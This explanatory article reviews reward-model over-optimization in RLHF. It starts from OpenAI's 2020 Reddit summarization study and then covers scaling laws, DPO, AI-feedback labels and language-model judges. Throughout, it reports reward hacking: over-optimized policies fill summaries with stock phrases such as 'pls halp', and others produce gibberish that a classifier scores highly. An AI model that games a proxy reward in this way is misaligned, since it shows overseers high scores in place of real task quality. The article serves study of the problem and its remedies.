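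According to OpenAI's announcement of the study, summaries were best when their predicted reward roughly matched the 99th percentile of the reference summaries. The reward model was thus a useful guide up to about the level of the top 1% of human-written summaries. It had few examples of better summaries, so higher scores were probably extrapolation.

Average reward is a better guide than KL divergence to when further optimization starts making summaries worse. PPO and best-of-N summaries with the same average reward were about equally good, even though their KL divergences from the starting model differed.

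### What the reward model had seen

The composition of the training data helps explain why the scores failed. Of the 47,145 comparisons used to train the third reward model, only 2,599 included a summary from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, and that policy was 1.8 nats from its supervised model. The most heavily optimized best-of-N summaries in the data were the best of 63, at 3.2 nats. The data therefore contained no human judgments of summaries from a policy at 19 nats, let alone 250.

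Stiennon and colleagues filled part of this gap by adding comparisons for the final reward model. About 12,000 of them included summaries from policies trained against the third reward model, at divergences of up to 19 nats. The final policies therefore moved no farther than policies whose summaries labelers had already judged. The reward model could still have been unreliable there, because a policy trained against a new reward model can move just as far in a different direction. But labelers preferred both final policies' summaries to the references.

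The researchers report only one PPO policy of each size trained against the final reward models, so there is no second curve to show how close those policies were to their own peak.

### Stock phrases on every topic

The paper prints eight summaries from an over-optimized policy. The original posts concern gymnastics, a work computer, old scars, a roommate's rent, a broken fridge, two girlfriends and a long spell of unemployment. All eight summaries contain three question marks in a row, the phrase "negatively effecting", some version of "thoght wise", the word "dumbass" and a closing "pls" or "pls halp". Six describe someone as acting "stubbornly", and four use the non-word "postponees".

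The fridge summary begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???". It then describes the lease as suffering "both financially and relationally" and ends with a plea for help.

Stiennon and colleagues describe these summaries as long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but say that they still reflect the rough gist of the posts. That is true of the summary about the landlord who would not repair the fridge, but it overstates the quality of some of the others. In the post about gymnastics, a 28-year-old man who calls himself very athletic asks if it is too late to start. The over-optimized summary leaves out his question and replaces it with the claim that he keeps putting the hobby off for logistical reasons and that this is harming his fitness. The summary of the post about the work computer omits the saved password and the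 replacement who watches Netflix all day, both of which are in the reference.

The paper does not explain why the reward model scored these phrases highly, but the training data suggests a reason. Most of the posts were about relationships, and whatever the topic, the stock phrases supply what a summary of such a post usually needs, such as who is behaving badly and what help the writer wants. The smaller final reward model had a milder form of the same weakness, giving higher scores to summaries that included a pointless "What should I do?"

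The misspellings are harder to explain. Reddit users often write carelessly, and the instructions told labelers to value summaries written in the style of the post, so the reward model may have learned not to penalize some informal spelling. Its training data probably included no comparisons in which a summary lost because it was written like this, so it had no examples from which to learn to penalize the fault.

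### Gibberish without a penalty

Ziegler and colleagues had seen a more complete collapse in their 2019 study. For a test task, they trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones, and used its output as the reward for continuing passages from books. When they trained a policy without the KL penalty, it continued every passage they printed with the same string: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier gave such text a 99.97% probability of being positive.

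A second policy received a bonus for variety instead of the penalty. Its continuations differed from one another but were still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", so rewarding variety alone was not enough to keep the text natural.

The classifier's score was itself the target and no people judged these continuations, so the policy had not drifted away from anyone's preferences. The example is useful because the classifier was trained to separate two kinds of real review, and nothing in that training taught it to give nonsense a low score. Some of the problem remained even with a penalty. Labelers preferred text from a policy trained on 5,000 human comparisons to text from the classifier-trained policy 77% of the time.

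The over-optimized summaries made more sense than these strings, perhaps because the summarization reward depended on the post. The final reward models could nearly always detect when a title belonged to another post. If the earlier reward model could do the same with summaries, a policy had to keep mentioning the fridge or the roommate to score well.

### Selection favors errors

Some gap between score and quality is unavoidable, even if a reward model's errors are purely random. Suppose each summary's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 100 summaries will score about 3.5 points above average. Quality and error vary by the same amount, so on average each accounts for half of those points. The winning summary is about 1.8 points better than average, and its score is about 1.8 points too high.

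If the error has a different variance from quality, the average quality of a summary that scores *s* points above the mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is the variance of quality and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the error. The fraction does not depend on *s*. Harder selection therefore yields a smaller gain than the score promises, but it never makes the summaries worse. Random errors of this kind can explain why the actual win rate fell behind the prediction, but not why it dropped.

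A small change to the example produces a drop in quality. Suppose one summary in 1,000 is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. These summaries are 3 points worse than average, but the reward model gives them a score of 10. The last column of the table shows the average quality of the winner in that case.

| Summaries to choose from | Winner's score, random errors only | Winner's quality, random errors only | Winner's quality, with rare strange summaries |
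|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | −3.0 |

With 10 candidates, the chance that one of them is strange is 1%, and the reward model works almost as well as before. With 1,000 candidates, the chance is 63%, and a strange summary almost always gets the highest reward if there is one. As the number of candidates grows, quality rises and then collapses, as in the PPO experiment. A test of agreement with labelers on ordinary samples would hardly reveal the problem, because 99.9% of the summaries in it would be normal.

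Reinforcement learning can reach this stage with much rarer text. Once the policy happens to write an overrated phrase, training makes the policy write it more often and get more reward for it. Shang and colleagues' observation that errors on rarely written answers do little harm holds only while those answers stay rare.

Quality can also fall if errors are independent of quality but have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. An extremely high score then almost always comes from an enormous error rather than from high quality. As the number of candidates grows, the average quality of the top-scoring summary falls back toward that of a randomly chosen one.

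Heavy-tailed errors would lower quality only to that of ordinary summaries, so they are an unlikely explanation for the summaries at 250 nats, which were plainly worse. If the errors were independent, the policy should also have favored different oddities on different posts. Instead, it used the same phrases for a post about a landlord and one about a gymnast, which points to a consistent fault in how the reward model scored text outside its training data.

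### Earlier sightings

Researchers had seen this effect before 2020. Paulus and colleagues saw it with ROUGE in 2017. Stiennon and colleagues also cite a 2019 robotics project in which Cabi and colleagues saw similar behavior in learned reward functions.

Christiano and colleagues ran into a related problem in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games. When they trained the reward model in advance and kept it fixed, the policy could behave bizarrely. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns. OpenAI's summarization researchers followed this advice in 2019 but only partly in 2020, when they collected labels between training runs instead.

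*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) traces the general worry about over-optimization to a 1960 article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener and connects it with Goodhart's law, the principle that optimizing a measure makes it a worse measure. Many researchers now call the problem reward hacking. The 2020 experiment contributed a comparison of predicted and actual human preferences for written text at many strengths of optimization.

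### Curves from a simulated judge

Plotting such curves with human labelers is expensive because neighboring policies differ only slightly in quality, so each point needs many comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the labelers with a "gold standard" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label pairs of outputs, trained other reward models (the proxies) on those labels, and then optimized against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

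They found that simple formulas fitted the results. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let *R* be the gain in gold score. Then

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The values of α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it learned from. (This β is not the strength of the KL penalty.) Roughly, α measures how fast the gold score improves at first, and β measures how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement.

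Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning and at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-N. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gold score under reinforcement learning would peak at a KL divergence of about 20 nats, 1.8 points above its starting level. The gain would be gone by about 148 nats, and beyond that the policy would be worse than the model it started from. For any values of α and β, the gain disappears at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence for reinforcement learning and at 4 times for best-of-N.

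PPO and best-of-N follow different curves against KL divergence, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar relationship between proxy score and gold score for both. This agrees with the 2020 comparison of the two methods.

Using a gold reward model as a simulated judge gives precise measurements but misses some failures, because a proxy trained on the gold model's labels can learn its flaws. If both models overrate long answers, a policy that writes ever longer answers will appear to improve. Real over-optimization could therefore start earlier than the fitted curves suggest.

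### Training without a separate reward model

If a separate reward model causes over-optimization, removing it might help. Direct alignment algorithms train a policy on human comparisons without one. They start from the formula for the policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty, and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

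β is again the strength of the penalty, and $c(x)$ depends only on the post, so it cancels out in a comparison of two summaries of the same post. The log ratio can therefore replace the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, and ordinary supervised training can fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, found that such policies have the same problem. With GPT-4 as the judge, win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the starting model. The formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted for reinforcement learning also described these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in *d* did about as well, so the results support the general shape of the curve more than the exact formula.

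The separate reward model was evidently not the root cause of over-optimization. A policy trained directly on comparisons still learns from a limited set of them, and it now extrapolates through its own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues found that it extrapolates from simple features such as length, and does so more when the model is small or the KL divergence is tightly limited. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it did not cure over-optimization and may have made it worse.

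### How far a set of comparisons can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton could describe how the curves change with the size of the proxy more neatly than how they change with the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues took up the question of data with a simple theoretical model, in which the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A policy has a KL divergence of at most *K* and learns from *M* comparisons. They proved that its average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed

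$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to any one prompt. It stands for how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others.

The bound has two sources. First, a policy that stays close to its starting point cannot be very selective, which limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, where $K$ is the divergence from that starting point in nats. Using a perfect score to choose the best of 100 responses gives a divergence of 3.6 nats, so the limit is 2.7σ, and the actual gain is 2.5σ. Second, a set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* responses and provides no information about the rest, so a policy can at best pick the best relevant response among those 2*M*. The expected maximum of many draws from a bell curve grows extremely slowly with their number.

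The KL divergence should therefore be about $\log(pM)$. A smaller one wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks over-optimization. Taken literally, with *p* at its maximum of 1, this formula gives about 11 nats for the 64,832 comparisons behind the final summarization reward models, somewhat less than the 14 and 18 nats of the final policies. These figures are only loosely comparable because PPO uses part of its divergence on changes that do not raise the reward. The theorem also assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose which responses to compare, but Stiennon and colleagues sent labelers summaries that earlier reward models had scored highly.

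Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of training data, using chatbot answers. They replaced human labelers with a 70-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each proxy for best-of-N selection on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score it reached for any *N* up to 8,192.

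For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve, proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$ plus a constant, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and growth in proportion to *M* explained only 57.1%, so the test establishes slow growth for that model but not its precise form. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

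Buying more labels of the same kind is unlikely to solve the problem. Increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

The experiment also has limits. The researchers used the gold scores to find the best *N*, which nobody can do when the true reward is unknown. Best-of-8,192 has a divergence of about 8 nats, far short of the range where the summaries deteriorated badly. The experiment used neither human judges nor reinforcement learning.

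The proof also suggests a cause of over-optimization. To show that a policy can come close to the bound, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy that scores each response by averaging the true rewards it might have, given the comparisons. For any policy that learns only from those comparisons, the expected proxy score equals the expected true reward, so a higher score means a better response on average. In the best-of-100 example, the ideal proxy would halve every score. It would give a summary unlike anything in the data a cautious score, based on how good such text usually is. Ordinary training does not produce this caution, and a reward model can overrate summaries most where it has the least evidence.

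### Which remedies held up

Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022, as Aouad and colleagues relate, that if no policy can gain proxy reward while losing true reward, then apart from trivial cases the proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Because this requirement is too strict, practical remedies instead limit the optimization, improve the reward model on the kinds of outputs the policy is moving toward, or make the reward more conservative.

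Limiting the optimization has the most direct support. In the 2020 experiment, policies with a strong KL penalty improved on the supervised model, and those with a very weak one got worse. But the penalty does not correct the reward model's errors. People still have to evaluate the summaries to find the right strength, and a penalty strong enough to be safe also prevents some real improvements.

Collecting new labels on the policy's own summaries addresses the cause more directly. Once labelers reject a few dozen summaries that end in "pls halp", the next reward model can learn to score them low. Results from the final summarization policies are encouraging, but they are not a controlled test of this approach, because Stiennon and colleagues also improved their training settings and cleaned the dataset between the third and fourth generations. Nor did they train a comparison policy using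 the same number of new labels collected only on the supervised model's summaries.

An ensemble, a group of reward models that differ in their random starting values or training data, can make the reward more cautious. The policy receives the models' average score, or a lower one when they disagree. If their errors were independent, averaging five models would cut the error variance to a fifth, and the best of 100 summaries in the earlier example would be 2.3 points better than average instead of 1.8. If half of the error variance were common to all five, it would be only 2.0 points better. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or deliberately pessimistic rewards reduced over-optimization. In the title of one of these studies, from 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues say that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

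Stiennon and colleagues' summarization reward models suggest that an ensemble could help detect over-optimization but would not fully prevent it. The versions with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters chose the same summary in 78.8% of pairs from the larger supervised model, but in only 71.4% of pairs from the larger trained policy. An ensemble needs this increased disagreement on optimized summaries to detect over-optimization. But both models also favored longer summaries more than labelers did. On the trained policy's summaries, they chose the longer one 62.0% and 59.8% of the time, compared with 55.8% for labelers. Averaging their scores would leave most of that bias in place, and a policy could still exploit it.

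## Reproductions and the reuse of the recipe in later RLHF

Stiennon and colleagues' procedure for training on human comparisons spread well beyond summarization. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) call it the standard approach for chatbots and name OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude among the models trained this way. OpenAI also released its Reddit comparisons, which researchers have since used to test changes to individual steps of the procedure.

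### From summaries to instructions

The procedure has four steps: supervised training, human comparisons, a reward model that returns one score, and PPO with a KL penalty. Later projects most clearly changed the first step. The 2020 supervised models imitated summaries that Reddit users had written. For their 2021 project on books, Wu and colleagues paid labelers to write summaries for the model to imitate. According to Huang and colleagues, paid labelers also wrote the demonstrations for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 language model trained to follow instructions, and these covered a much wider variety of tasks. Huang and colleagues describe the other three steps in the same terms for both InstructGPT and the Reddit summaries.

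Researchers outside OpenAI had trouble reproducing the InstructGPT version of the recipe. Small implementation details can make training unstable, each run takes a long time, and long answers, such as 800 lines of code, are hard to judge. Huang and colleagues therefore went back to Reddit summaries, which are short and have faults that are fairly easy to spot.

### An open reproduction

The researchers who reproduced OpenAI's work used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in sizes of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size with four random seeds and used one learning rate throughout, whereas OpenAI had searched for a good rate at each stage. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, then compared the models' summaries with the reference summaries.

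The win rate rose with model size, as it had in the 2020 results, and reached almost 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy. GPT-3.5, rather than human raters, judged the summaries. The two larger sizes also beat the 1.3-billion-parameter policy that OpenAI had released, but both were at least twice as large, so this does not show that the open version matches OpenAI's at equal size.

The reward models' accuracy on held-out Reddit comparisons also rose with size, from 62.8% to 66.9% to 68.9%. The gain was about 2.2 points per doubling of parameters, close to the 1.8 points that Stiennon and colleagues found. Accuracy on news summaries was almost the same, at 62.7%, 66.5% and 68.6%, even though the models had not trained on any news comparisons. This is good independent support for OpenAI's finding that the reward carries over to news.

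Accuracy depended heavily on how sure the labeler was. The table gives the largest reward model's accuracy on Reddit comparisons for each rating on the labelers' nine-point scale.

| Labeler's mark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.5% | 71.8% | 67.4% | 58.9% | 58.1% | 65.5% | 70.4% | 76.5% |

On the labelers' confidence scale, 1 and 9 both indicate high confidence, and the middle values indicate hesitation. Huang and colleagues read 1 as very low confidence and were puzzled that the reward model was so accurate there. The model was more accurate where the labeler found the choice easy.

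Two of the runs with 1 billion parameters collapsed. Their KL divergence from the supervised model reached about 50 and 85 nats, which at a β of 0.05 means a penalty of 2.5 and 4.25 points of reward. Their total reward was still higher than in the other runs, but GPT-3.5 chose their summaries less than 20% of the time. The policy had learned to run its words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme". Runs with the same settings and different random seeds did not collapse, so one successful run is weak evidence that a KL penalty is strong enough.

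### Details that affect training

Huang and colleagues list 25 details of the implementation. Several of them can spoil a run without producing any error message.

Huang and colleagues gave padding its own token, separate from the end marker. A training program handles texts in batches of equal length, so it fills out the shorter ones with a padding token and leaves the padding out of the loss. Programmers often reuse the end marker as padding, but then the loss also leaves out the real end marker, and the model never learns to stop.

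Reproductions also need to read the reward at the right token. The reward model's output layer produces a number at every token, but training fits only the one at the end marker. The others are almost always negative and have no meaning as scores. In one summary that ended "leave me alone?", the number was −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end marker, which was the summary's reward.

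Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, causes a different problem. It makes the probability of the same summary vary from one calculation to the next. The probability ratio that PPO clips should be exactly 1 before the first update, but with dropout it is not, so noise affects the updates. Dropout also makes the KL penalty unreliable. Huang and colleagues turned it off at every stage.

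Huang and colleagues explain what goes wrong for these three details but do not measure how large the effect is. They did directly test reward whitening, an optional step that divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. With whitening, the policies wrote shorter summaries and won less often. Among summaries of similar length, the two versions did about equally well, so whitening seems to have lowered the win rate mainly by shortening the summaries.

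Huang and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning had changed the models by checking how highly the original Pythia model ranked each token in a summary. It ranked most tokens first, and the exceptions were mainly at the beginning and end of the summary. They conclude that most of the ability to summarize arguably comes from pretraining. That is plausible, but the count understates the effect of fine-tuning, because a different opening can change the rest of the summary even if the original model ranks each later token first.

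### Training without a reward model

The original procedure learns a score from human choices and then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy on that score. In 2020, some readers of that year's study asked why one could not train on the preferences directly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do so. Its method, DPO, is the best known of the direct alignment algorithms and, like the others, is prone to over-optimization.

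DPO uses the usual pairwise loss but replaces the reward model's score with β times the log ratio between the policy and the supervised model. If β is 0.05 and the log ratio is 10 nats higher for the preferred summary, the implied score difference is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. Training uses only the existing comparisons, so it requires no new summaries from the policy, no reward model and no value function.

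On the Reddit task, GPT-4 chose the DPO policy's summaries over the references 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a PPO policy. DPO also did better on news articles. DPO is much simpler than PPO, yet it can get about the same result from the same comparisons. The four-point lead doesn't establish that DPO is better, because a PPO result depends on many details of the kind that Huang and colleagues describe.

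Huang and colleagues also tested how well DPO's log ratios predict labelers' choices. They trained DPO and ordinary reward models on the same comparisons in the same order. The reward models were more accurate at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. One explanation they give is that a reward model can widen the gap between two scores by adjusting a single output layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens. At a β of 0.05, a score difference of 1 requires the log ratios to differ by 20 nats.

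They also found that DPO generally lowered the log ratios of both summaries in a pair, so the policy became less likely to write the preferred summary as well as the rejected one. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios, which still grows if the rejected summary's log ratio falls faster.

### AI labels in place of human ones

DPO keeps the human comparisons and removes the reward model. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) kept the reward model but used a language model instead of people to make the comparisons, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

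They took the pairs of summaries that OpenAI's labelers had compared and gave them to PaLM 2 Large, a Google model. Labeling a pair took three steps:

1. The model wrote out its reasons for thinking one summary better.
2. The program added these reasons to the prompt and recorded the probabilities the model gave to answering "1" and "2".
3. It repeated the process with the summaries in reverse order and averaged the results, because the order affects the model's choice.

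The result is a probability such as 0.6, whereas a human label records only which summary won. With a label of 0.6, the reward model's loss is lowest when the two scores differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, but with a human label the loss on that comparison keeps falling as the winner's lead grows.

Lee and colleagues trained one policy on the AI labels and another on the original human labels, both with a version of REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than PPO. People then ranked the summaries.

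| Comparison | Share of wins for the first policy |
|---|---|
| AI labels against supervised model | 71% |
| Human labels against supervised model | 73% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% |

This is stronger evidence than most later results on the task because people judged the summaries. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the supervised model, but they still beat it after an adjustment for length. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Training on both kinds of label together did no better than training on human labels alone.

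The AI labels matched the human ones 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73% to 77% agreement between people that Stiennon and colleagues had reported. The comparison favors the AI labels because Lee and colleagues tested them only on pairs where the human labeler had been confident, giving a score of 1, 2, 8 or 9. Huang and colleagues' reward models were also much more accurate on such pairs than on the rest.

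The size of the labeling model strongly affected how often its labels agreed with people's judgments, but it had little effect on the trained policy. Agreement was 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large, 73.8% for Small and 62.7% for Extra-Small, which was the same size as the policy. A policy trained on Extra-Small's labels still beat the supervised model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for Large's labels, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate test with two policies, labels that agreed more often with people produced a clearly better policy. Label accuracy evidently matters, but a 15-point drop may do little harm, perhaps because errors partly cancel out over tens of thousands of comparisons.

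Lee and colleagues also tried dropping the reward model along with the human labels, and had a language model rate each summary from 1 to 10 during training. The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, so probabilities of 0.2 for a 6, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.3 for an 8 produce a score of 7.1. With Extra-Small as the rater, people preferred the resulting policy to the supervised model 74% of the time, and to the policy trained on Extra-Small's comparisons 60% of the time.

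This returns to ratings, which Ziegler and colleagues had abandoned because labelers used the scale differently and their standards shifted. Using one fixed model with one prompt as the rater largely avoids both problems. It also avoids relying on a reward model that has seen only the starting policy's summaries, though a policy could still learn to exploit the rater's mistakes.

Human and AI labels may lead to different faults. Lee and colleagues noticed that the human-label policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as an author's age, while the AI-label policy wrote more run-on sentences. However, when people ranked summaries of 70 posts for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the differences were not statistically significant. Several of the AI-label summaries also ended with "How do I get over this?" although the question was not in the post. OpenAI's smaller reward model similarly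 favored added questions. Since that model was trained on human labels, the cause may be the Reddit posts, many of which are requests for relationship advice.

### Less varied summaries

Kirk and colleagues used the same comparisons to study the procedure's side effects. They started from LLaMA, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, and compared supervised training, PPO and best-of-16 sampling. They used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with the references.

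Kirk and colleagues found that best-of-16 did best on both Reddit posts and news articles, followed by PPO and then the supervised model. All three did worse on news by similar amounts. The reward model's accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 71.6%, so the drop for best-of-16 probably came from the supervised model that wrote the candidates. PPO's second place is weak evidence against the algorithm, because Kirk and colleagues saved computation by training only the top fifth of the network's layers and using one network for both the policy and the value function. Stiennon and colleagues had found that sharing a network lowered the reward.

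To measure variety, they drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. They counted the different word sequences in the summaries and used embeddings to measure how similar the summaries were in meaning. A third measure used a language model to find sentences that contradicted or implied one another. PPO's summaries of a given post were much less varied than the supervised model's on the first two measures and about as varied on the third.

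They then compared one summary from each of the 500 posts. PPO's summaries were again less varied, though by a much smaller margin, which suggests that they shared some features regardless of the post's topic. The over-optimized policy of 2020, which wrote "pls halp" on every topic, is an extreme case. The reward alone does not explain the loss of variety, since best-of-16 used the same reward model and its summaries varied at least as much from post to post as the supervised model's.

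Kirk and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty made the summaries of a given post less varied and generally worse. A stronger penalty should instead restore some variety, because it holds the policy closer to the supervised model. Kirk and colleagues do not explain the result, which conflicts with one of the reasons that Ziegler, Stiennon and their colleagues had given for using the penalty.

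The loss of variety matters little to someone who wants one good summary. It matters more for story writing, or for anyone who wants to choose among several versions. It also makes further labeling harder, because people agree less often about which of two similar summaries is better.

### What a model's verdict can show

Most of these studies used a language model as the judge instead of human labelers, which is cheap enough to do for thousands of summaries. The table shows how often each judge preferred a policy's summaries to the same kind of Reddit reference summary.

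| Study | Policy | Judge | Wins against references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | PPO, 6.7 billion parameters | Trained labelers | 70% |
| Huang and colleagues | PPO, 6.9 billion parameters | GPT-3.5 | Almost 80% |
| *Direct Preference Optimization* | PPO | GPT-4 | 57% |
| *Direct Preference Optimization* | DPO | GPT-4 | 61% |
| Lee and colleagues | REINFORCE, human labels | People | 80% |
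| Lee and colleagues | REINFORCE, AI labels | People | 79% |
| Kirk and colleagues | PPO, 7 billion parameters | GPT-4, 25 posts | 40% |
| Kirk and colleagues | PPO, 7 billion parameters | People, same 25 posts | 48% |

Win rates from different studies are clearly not comparable, because the policies and the instructions to the judge differ. Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to consider accuracy, coverage and coherence, which favors longer summaries, whereas Kirk and colleagues told GPT-4 that a good summary is "both precise and concise", which does not. Kirk and colleagues adapted their prompt from the DPO study, where GPT-4 had favored long summaries more than people did.

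A model can rank policies within one study under fixed conditions. Researchers usually justify this by how often the model agrees with people. GPT-4 matched OpenAI's labelers on 71.7% of Reddit comparisons and 65.5% of news comparisons, about as often as the labelers matched each other. But a model can pass this test and still give an inaccurate win rate, as Kirk and colleagues' own check with human raters shows. That check covered 25 posts or articles for each row, with two raters for each summary.

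| Summaries | Wins according to GPT-4 | Wins according to people | Agreement on single comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Reddit | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Supervised, Reddit | 40% | 40% | 72% |
| PPO, news | 24% | 30% | 74% |
| Supervised, news | 8% | 30% | 72% |

GPT-4 chose the model's news summary over the reference 8% of the time before PPO and 24% after, while human raters saw no improvement. For the supervised news summaries, GPT-4 and the raters disagreed on 28% of comparisons, about the same as in the other rows. Random disagreements would have largely canceled out, but the raters chose the model's summary 22 points more often than GPT-4 did. That gap means that in about 25 of every 28 disagreements, the rater chose the model's summary and GPT-4 chose the reference.

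Kirk and colleagues took the check as evidence of good agreement. But each row covers only 25 articles, so each rate has a standard error of up to about 10 points. The check is therefore too small to establish that GPT-4 is biased on news, or to rule out a bias large enough to create the difference between PPO and supervised training there.

A judge's preferences may also match the reward model's. In Huang and colleagues' reproduction, GPT-3.5 agreed with the smallest reward models on about 40% of comparisons, and with the two larger sizes on 73% and 77%. Win rates rose with model size, and some of that rise could therefore reflect a closer match with GPT-3.5's preferences, although the larger reward models also agreed more often with people.

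Researchers still report win rates on this task. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) use the task to test a way of repairing a trained policy. They find unsatisfactory summaries, trace each one to the training comparisons that best explain its high reward, and reverse the effect of those comparisons on the reward model. Then they train the policy further on the posts it had summarized badly, with a KL penalty to preserve its summaries of other posts.

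The table gives win rates over the supervised model on new Reddit posts, before and after the repair. ReMax is another reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Model and algorithm | Judged by a reward model | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters, PPO | 65.8% → 76.8% | 70.4% → 79.2% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters, ReMax | 62.7% → 75.6% | 71.2% → 80.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, PPO | 63.6% → 75.2% | 68.4% → 72.5% |
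| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters, ReMax | 69.6% → 77.4% | 67.9% → 78.1% |

The reward model in the first column is a poor measure of this method. Its training data included OpenAI's Reddit comparisons, so it may share faults with the reward the policy was trained on. Liu and colleagues also used it to pick out the unsatisfactory summaries, so the method was partly aimed at raising its scores. GPT-4 was not used to choose them, which makes the second column more convincing. The gain was smaller under GPT-4 in three of the four rows, and for Llama 2 with PPO it was 4 points instead of 12. People helped set the cutoff score for unsatisfactory summaries, but they did not compare the final summaries.

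### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks can now use verifiable rewards instead of learned ones. A verifiable reward comes from an outside check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats verifiable rewards as an extension of RLHF, alongside AI feedback. They require no model of human preferences, so a policy cannot exploit such a model's errors, although it may still exploit gaps in the check.

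This method mostly does not apply to summaries. A program can check a summary's length or look for required keywords, as Jiang and colleagues did for chatbot answers, but judging whether the summary captures the point of a post still requires a person or a model that stands in for one.

For such tasks, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, points to rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. OpenAI's 2020 instructions to labelers listed six qualities in rough order of importance and were already close to a rubric. People applied those criteria and a reward model learned from the results, whereas a language model can now apply the criteria itself, much as in Lee and colleagues' direct ratings.

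The 2026 review reduces AI feedback to two statistical questions: how closely the AI's preferences match people's, and how the AI's biases affect the policy trained on those preferences. It also describes recent work on correcting a large set of biased AI labels with a small set of careful human ones. Human comparisons would then still serve as a check on the AI labels, even where most of the training data no longer comes from people.
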